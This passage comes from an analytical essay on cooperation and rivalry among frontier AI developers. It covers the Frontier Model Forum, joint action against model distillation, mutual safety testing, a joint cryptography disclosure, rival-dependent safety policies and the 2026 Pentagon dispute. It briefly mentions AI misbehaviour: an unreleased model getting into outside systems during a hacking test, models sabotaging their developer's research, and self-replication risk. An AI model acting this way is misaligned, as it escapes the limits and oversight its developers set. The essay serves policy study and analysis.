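Neither account describes any of these improvements or gives the number of warnings passed between members, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or whether one or two give and the rest receive. This matters because each member benefits from its rivals' warnings even if it sends none. The Forum also does not say whether a warning ever changed a company's release plans.

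Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Attackers can use a published jailbreak, and companies would share less if they expected the information to become public. But the Forum could publish how many warnings fell into each category, and how many members sent at least one, without helping attackers. The count for capabilities of concern would be the most informative. All three examples in the February update could come from companies defending models they already have, and that kind of information is easier to share than news that an unreleased model can do something dangerous.

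The Forum still counts as a working joint institution, though this is less certain than its own reports suggest. Rivals have funded and attended it for three years and have used it to negotiate a difficult legal agreement. In February 2026, it planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May.

### Distillation and the common enemy

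The best-known use of the Forum concerns distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Companies do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) deals with outsiders who do it covertly and usually against the stronger model's terms of use. A distiller might send the model thousands of hard problems, get it to write out its reasoning, and train on the problems, reasoning and answers. It might also ask the model to correct another model's reasoning, or to explain how it grades answers. Ordinary customers make the same kinds of request, so a single company may struggle to identify the distillers.

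Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from the Washington security institute FDD, notes that all three had been targets and that Anthropic had accused three Chinese firms of distillation in February.

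The companies have a real safety argument. Distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the distiller releases the copy openly, anyone can misuse it. But the companies also have a commercial motive. FDD points out that many of the Chinese models allegedly trained this way are cheaper than the American ones or free to run. The three companies would probably have wanted to stop the copying even if the copies had been safe.

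Cooperation of this kind is weak evidence that the companies form a society, because actors that form only a system can also join forces against a third party. Sparta, for example, defeated Athens with money from Persia, which Bull uses as an example of an outsider.

Other joint efforts in 2026 followed a similar pattern. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies taking the same position in Washington on the risks of powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. As closed developers, both stand to benefit if officials scrutinise their open competitors. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than a hundred other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)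 reported that the letter called for "collective action" to strengthen defences.

Rivals seem to cooperate more readily against outsiders than on restraining themselves. Three Forum members were reportedly sharing information about distillation within about six weeks of the Forum's brief on it. But the Forum has produced no common rule in three years about when a member must delay a model.

That comparison is a little unfair, since the channel for sharing already existed by 2026 and an agreement to delay products would raise harder antitrust questions. But the main reason for the difference is probably that a company loses almost nothing by describing a distiller's methods to its rivals, and may get a useful description back, while it may lose customers to those rivals if it delays a model.

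### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and both published their results on 27 August. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that they wanted to find problems each company's own tests might have missed. Among other things, they tested for a tendency to make up facts and for misalignment, which means behaving in ways a model's developers did not intend.

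OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* called the results mixed. Anthropic found that o3, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse.

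This is better evidence of a society than the work on distillation, because it concerned the companies' own products and there was no outside enemy. Each company let a direct competitor look for faults and publish them, and Anthropic publicly rated a rival's model above its own. A company that cared only about beating the other would have had little reason to do that, although both gained some credit for openness.

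However, the stakes were low because the models were already on the market. A bad result could embarrass a company but not delay a launch. A stronger version would cover models before release, with the understanding that the developer would answer serious findings before going ahead. Without an intermediary, that would mean showing a competitor an unreleased product, which is a lot to ask of a company.

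### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that researchers at each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Anthropic's version of the statement (2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

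The companies had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They promised to strengthen the safeguards on their models, including those they use only internally, so that they would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

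The joint statement followed a confusing week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that on the Monday, Anthropic said its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era. This attack was separate from the weaknesses described in the joint statement. On the Wednesday, the National Security Agency called for faster upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and cryptocurrencies fell sharply. Competing accounts from the two companies could have made the confusion worse.

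This dealing resembles diplomacy more than any other between developers. Two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on a single text about a sensitive matter, including what to leave out. Each published it with its own name first. Diplomats have a similar custom, called the alternat, in which each state's copy of a treaty names that state first.

Each company also needed the other to cooperate, because if only one had kept its methods secret or stopped its models from helping attackers, an attacker could have turned to the other. By withholding the dates, each company also gave up the chance to show that it had got there first, even though AI developers compete hard for scientific credit.

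Government involvement weakens this as evidence about the companies' relations with each other. Caputo and colleagues describe the companies and the administration issuing coordinated statements, and the director of national intelligence linked the companies' conduct to commitments they made in an accord with the White House. Both companies might have stayed quiet about their methods only because officials wanted them to. The statement also does not specify whether either company told the other about its findings before the government knew of both. A model that can find weaknesses in widely used cryptography seems to fit the Forum's category of capabilities of concern, but the companies do not mention the Forum.

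### Complaints and sacrifices

The founding of the Forum and these later dealings are good evidence that the developers recognise a common interest. They provide much less evidence about whether members have broken the rules. No member has publicly accused another of misusing shared information, which could mean that everyone has kept the rules or that any quarrel stayed private.

A more revealing case is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. All four were still members when Meserole testified in June, and the Forum's list of publications through July has no title on the subject. The companies may not have broken any Forum rule, because a member only has to show that its reviews could lead to a delay. But the Forum exists to promote safety among rivals, and it made no evident objection when most of its members retreated from their strongest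 safety promise.

None of these dealings passes the test of costly restraint either. The cryptography statement comes closest, but the companies gave up some credit and secrecy rather than a product, and did so in consultation with the government.

Three of the Forum's founders now want a body with a more demanding role than the Forum's. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that they had first wanted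 federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

The planned authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies are creating it alongside the Forum instead of giving the Forum these tasks, which suggests that they do not see the Forum as a place for binding rules. They are basing the authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel its members, but Stan reports that the companies have not yet said what enforcement powers the authority would have.

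## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Individual developers' own policies contain the most demanding promises about when a company must hold a model back, a question that neither the joint pledges nor the Frontier Model Forum settles. Several of these policies now depend on what competitors do.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. By AGI, the company meant AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance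 that the other project would succeed within two years.

This promise comes closer to a duty owed to a rival than anything in the White House or Seoul pledges. But OpenAI made it alone, and kept the right to judge whether a competitor's values were good enough and how close the competitor was to building AGI. A company that wants to keep competing will rarely judge that a rival meets both conditions. No rival seems to have publicly invoked the clause.

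OpenAI later cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns. Euronews (2026) reported that the company published new principles in April 2026 that left out the promise. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy was to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. That view gives anyone less reason to step aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company seems to have let the promise lapse without formally withdrawing it.

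### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made a more concrete promise that did not depend on what rivals did. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. Keeping the promise would leave less computing power for products, since a chip that runs safety experiments can't train or serve a product at the same time.

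Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn later reported in Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never came close to getting a fifth of the compute and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

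Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. In August 2024, after US senators had asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Altman wrote that it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This promise covers more computing power than the original, because OpenAI kept buying chips after July 2023. But much more work counts towards it, including work OpenAI would have had to do anyway, such as blocking harmful requests to ChatGPT. Without published accounts of how OpenAI divides its chips, outsiders cannot check either promise.

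The episode is a reason not to blame every broken promise on rivals. Competition may have increased OpenAI's demand for chips, but the team lost them to other work inside the company, and OpenAI didn't need a clause about competitors to break its promise.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those laboratories use for dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic became able to build a more capable model before it could protect that model, the company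 would pause training or delay release.

Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips, and at least every three months. It aimed to set the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin, so that a model would not pass the dangerous point between tests. If a test triggered and the protections were not ready, training would stop. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

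Anthropic also held that a catastrophic risk from another company's model did not make the same risk acceptable from its own. It measured a model's danger against what people could already do with tools such as search engines and textbooks. In a footnote, it excluded other companies' language models from that baseline, saying it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom." The policy made one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A commercial rival with poor safeguards would not have qualified. In such an emergency, Anthropic would have to consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

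By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a footnote that allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add only a little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate.

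Anthropic's changelog does not list this footnote in either 2025 update, so it probably dates from the October 2024 rewrite. In the changelog's summary of that rewrite, Anthropic doesn't mention the footnote either, and says it is maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The change that drew so much attention in 2026 had therefore begun earlier, with this footnote.

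### What Anthropic gave up in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund call it, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic dropped both its general promise to pause and its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It also stopped specifying in advance which controls more dangerous future models would require.

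In place of these, the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping its level 3 protections against the misuse of models for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The recommendations are more ambitious. For example, once AI can do the work of a company's whole research staff, a developer should be able to argue strongly that neither the best-resourced attackers nor its own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

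The company also added duties. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It publicly grades its progress toward these goals, though it calls them "not hard commitments". Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

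- **Unclear tests.** Some models came close to a threshold, but nobody could establish whether they had passed it. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.
- **Slow government.** The company had hoped that officials would step in as the dangers became clearer. Politics had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
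- **Impossible requirements.** The research institute RAND had described a level of security that could stop the most capable state attackers, and judged it "currently not possible" to achieve. A promise to pause until a company reached that level might have become a promise to stop indefinitely.

The underlying collective-action argument was that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence anybody. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that a blunter statement to Business Insider attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

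The third reason is the strongest. The first is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but it does not explain why the safeguards should depend on rivals. The argument about competition is weaker as an explanation of what changed, because Anthropic had foreseen a race to the bottom in 2023 and promised to plan its finances around a pause. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, having to pause while careless rivals move on, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before it had been tested.

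### Critics and defenders of the change

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the developers closely, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many well-informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some had concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Many now expected the company to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. He also asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

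The company's defenders thought the old promise had been a mistake. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

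The mast is an awkward image for the defence. Odysseus knew that he would want to be free once he heard the Sirens, so he had his crew tie him up and told them to ignore his pleas. Anthropic's 2023 policy, by contrast, allowed changes if the board approved them, after consulting a trust that the company had set up to protect its mission, and if the company published them first. Anthropic therefore strictly followed its own rules when it dropped the pause, and the charge of a broken promise is fair only about the substance. Employees, customers and officials had good reason to think that the commitment to pause would survive the arrival of strong competitors, because under the 2023 policy a rival's recklessness was no excuse.

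Anthropic did argue its case openly, which by Bull's standard is much better than silence and better than xAI's handling of its missed deadline. Its explanation also preserves part of the rule, because Anthropic still holds that developers ought to meet the stricter standard together. In April it added what it called a minor clarification, that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but any company has that freedom, whether or not it has ever promised anything.

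### The clauses compared

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has had a clause about rivals since April 2025. The framework has two danger thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept them, with oversight from a board committee.

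This version has remained in use through several announcements of a successor. OpenAI was preparing a new one in August 2026, but in September *Path to Astra* still used the 2025 framework to classify OpenAI's Astra model as the first to reach the Critical threshold for hacking. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer safeguards for training.

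In the introduction to the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do society much less good unless all the relevant developers apply them. It therefore offered those safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

| Policy | Trigger | Permitted or required change | Duty to announce it |
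|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and its safeguards stay more protective | Must publicly acknowledge the adjustment |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | May not adopt its own | None attached to the clause |
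| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its required safeguards | Must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, July 2026: in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model | Must delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead | None specific to the clause |
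| Anthropic, July 2026: careful rivals | Strong evidence that all competitors at that level can show their models are safe | Must match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary | None specific to the clause |
| Anthropic, July 2026: relative risk | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk from rivals' models | May go ahead; its board and trust must approve if the argument plays a major role | Must explain the comparison with rivals in a risk report, though it may redact the public version |

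The two commitments to delay apply only to models that can automate AI research. Under another commitment, if a rival finds a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it but would not necessarily delay anything.

OpenAI and Anthropic start from opposite defaults. OpenAI's safeguards apply until it confirms that a rival has behaved badly, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay arises only when it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are behaving well. The difference matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, because OpenAI must then keep its safeguards while Anthropic has no duty to delay. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

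Its scenarios also leave a gap. If a competitor with weak safeguards is a month behind Anthropic, for example, Anthropic has no secure lead and its competitors are not all careful, so neither commitment to delay applies. A promise to wait would be most useful in this kind of race. The company writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its commitments do not cover, but it leaves that decision to itself.

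Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the framework more broadly, saying that it "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about Critical capabilities.

A policy can also depend on rivals without mentioning them. In its 2025 framework, Meta reserved its strictest response for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a competitor has already released a model with the same ability, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable that outcome. Anthropic has partly closed this loophole for novel chemical and biological weapons by comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

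### Competition or reciprocity

These clauses can be read as protection against competitors. Each company wants credit for its safeguards but does not want to lose customers by being the only one to keep them, so it reserves the right to relax them and to decide for itself when to do so. On this reading, the clauses fit Bull's definition of a system literally, because they make rivals' behaviour a written element in each company's calculations.

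But states that share rules also make those rules conditional. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Any of the three could exceed its limit if a country outside the agreement threatened its security by building ships. It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why. They could then build in proportion, and all three were to consult. The three navies still had a common rule, and the escape clause made it safer to accept.

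OpenAI's clause has some of the same features. The company must check the facts, admit publicly what it is doing and stay within limits. But the clause has no other parties, whereas the three naval powers had agreed their limits with one another, so each had something to lose if the others left. OpenAI need not warn the offending rival or give it a chance to improve, and its summary of the clause has no provision for restoring the safeguards if the rival improves. Reciprocity can discipline a rival only if the rival gains something by behaving well.

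Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is closer to real reciprocity. If its rivals can prove that they take precautions, Anthropic must take similar ones, so they need not fear that it will undercut them. Anthropic presents this as a way to avoid an accidental race to the bottom, if others also "invest in legible demonstrations" that they put safety first. But the commitment applies only if all competitors at the frontier are careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it.

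Reciprocity also suits some rules better than others. Navies have reason to match a rival's warships because those ships threaten them, but a dangerous model mostly threatens people outside the competing companies. States recognise a similar difference in war. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid reprisals against prisoners of war, even if the enemy mistreats the prisoners it holds. A developer that weakens its protections because a rival has done so exposes the public to more danger for something the public did not do. Anthropic's 2023 footnote was closer to this view than anything in its later policies.

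The reply is that one company's restraint may protect nobody. This is plausible for misuse. If a competitor's unguarded model will already help anyone build a weapon, a terrorist can use that one, and safeguards on a second model achieve little. The reply is much less convincing for dangers that arise inside a company's own model, such as a model that sabotages the research its developer gives it, because a second such model adds another source of accidents. If five developers each decide that their own contribution to the risk is small, their combined contribution may still be significant.

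On balance, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses fit the competitive reading at least as well as the rule-bound one, so they are not evidence of a society. Anthropic's commitments are harder to explain by self-interest alone, because a company that cared only about winning would not need to promise a delay while it was ahead. But a delay also sets a company back least when its lead is secure. For now, the promise to match careful rivals is an offer that no other developer has publicly accepted.

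What companies do may differ from what their policies allow. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a hacking test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to take the same steps. But it had an embarrassing failure to fix, and a company that felt no obligation to its competitors might have done the same.

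### A shared rule or imitation

In 2023, Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy its safety policy, in what it called a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, which Anthropic counts among the policy's successes. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first in May 2024.

Developers can have similar safety frameworks without following a shared rule. The basic idea came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and METR, which advised Anthropic on its first version, so some of the resemblance comes from common advice. Governments then made publishing a framework part of the Seoul pledges, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require one by law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document to show how it meets such laws, while keeping the Preparedness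 Framework for practices that go beyond them. Now that the law requires some kind of framework, having one is little evidence of how developers regard each other.

A better test is how rivals reacted when a company departed from the common pattern. Between autumn 2024 and spring 2025, the three leading developers all seem to have added clauses that let them relax their safeguards if others lagged. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, no rival appears to have complained that it had relied on it, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta retreated from their own promises too. This looks more like imitation than rule-following, and imitation can lower standards as easily as raise them.

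The companies nonetheless share an assumption they would need for a common rule, that one developer can judge another's precautions by a standard both understand. OpenAI relies on it when it writes of "comparable safeguards", as does Anthropic when it writes of arguments "in the spirit of" its recommendations. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers in a credible industry-wide safety regime would also need to guard their model weights against theft only by those outside it. That would be a real privilege of membership, but the regime does not yet exist.

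## The Pentagon dispute of 2026: did rivals hold the same line?

In early 2026, the US Defense Department told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, although the department could buy AI from its competitors. Those competitors had to decide whether to insist on similar limits while the department, a very large customer, was looking for a replacement.

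### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military terms were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

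In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave a different reason for each limit. He objected to surveillance on principle, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would not have met that concern. His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, was mainly practical. He accepted that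 they might one day be critical to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to power them.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The designation shuts a supplier out of sensitive defence systems, and Congress created it to stop adversaries from sabotaging them. Hegseth also said the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns.

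Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help move the work to another provider. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day.

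Anthropic and the department kept talking even then. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. Fortune quoted her as writing that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command.

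On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public, denied the company a proper chance to respond beforehand, and gone beyond what the law allowed. The department was still free to choose another supplier. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its case rested on the claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

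The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the 2–1 majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling allows the department to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar it from defence work. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, having called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

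On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

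### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main terms of its deal and three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The first two are also Anthropic's limits. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes", which is nearly the wording Anthropic had rejected.

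| Point | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's terms, as amended on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws"; the ban covers data the government buys |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of such weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
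| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, plus OpenAI's own filters, cloud-only access and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

Anthropic's limits are stricter as written. OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where another rule already requires human control, so the department might loosen it by changing its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published text gives a date for the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites for testing requirements, but not for the policies that determine when a human must be in control.

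The surveillance clause was also weaker when OpenAI signed. The original text ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information but did not expressly cover commercially purchased data, which was Amodei's example of surveillance that the law permits. The amendment added that coverage three days after the deal. OpenAI therefore signed before it had clear wording on the point that mattered most to Anthropic.

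OpenAI has the stronger argument on enforcement. The District Court found that Anthropic could neither enforce its limits technically nor see how the department used Claude, whereas OpenAI can run and update its own filters. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which its cloud-only deal does not allow. That argument is good for a drone that must work without a connection, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a connected weapon.

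These terms are hard to reconcile with the department's case against Anthropic. The department told the courts that Anthropic might tamper with its model, yet it let OpenAI keep full discretion over its filters, which is more control over a working model than Anthropic ever had. The department seems to have objected more to Anthropic's open insistence on limits than to any technical power to impose them.

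### What rival leaders did

OpenAI publicly opposed the designation and asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic. OpenAI stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, so these actions are some evidence of a sense of common rules. But OpenAI also had a selfish reason to object, because the government could treat it the same way in a later dispute.

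The two chief executives were much less friendly. Sam Altman had publicly ruled out using OpenAI's models in autonomous weapons earlier that week while already negotiating with the department, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying a report in The Atlantic. In a leaked memo to staff on 27 February, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about them. He also accused Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump", and Fortune reported that Altman made what looked like a veiled reply.

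This dispute is better evidence of a shared rule than the companies' silence over missed Seoul deadlines. Amodei complained that a competitor had given way on a limit, not only that it had won a customer. OpenAI answered Anthropic's published arguments one by one and claimed to hold the same limits more securely, although it could have said that no company should restrict the military of an elected government. In Bull's account, a rule remains in force when an accused party defends itself in this way. However, Amodei wrote the memo for his own employees, and OpenAI had its own employees and customers to reassure.

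Google's position is harder to establish. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had voiced support for Anthropic's stance, according to The Decoder. More than 100 of Google's AI employees still wrote to him demanding that the company draw the same red lines, which suggests it had not yet done so. Hegseth had required every AI contract to permit "any lawful use", and the military was using xAI's Grok by September, so xAI probably accepted the department's terms. In the Washington appeal, four technology trade associations filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic, but no rival developer filed one in its own name.

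### What their employees did

Employees of Google and OpenAI went further than their companies. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked the leaders of both to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the department's demands (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Early on, 175 Google employees and nearly 50 OpenAI employees had signed. The OpenAI figure rose to nearly 100 within hours of Altman's announcement. By 10 March the total was nearly 900, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put it at almost a thousand. The signatories were still a small share of the two workforces, since Google alone employs well over 100,000 people.

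Some employees at rival companies also supported Anthropic in court. By Gizmodo's count, 37 people from Google and OpenAI, including Dean, signed a brief supporting Anthropic in March; Lin's order mentions 38 employees of major AI companies. They signed in a personal capacity. Employees of the two companies also filed in the Washington case. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy. As with xAI's missing safety report in 2025, individual staff defended a common standard more openly than their employers did.

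The letter also contains a theory of why restraint fails. The signatories wrote that the department was trying to make each company fear the other would give in. According to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*, they added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." This is right if each company would refuse as long as it knew the others would too, but not if each would rather have the contract whatever the others do.

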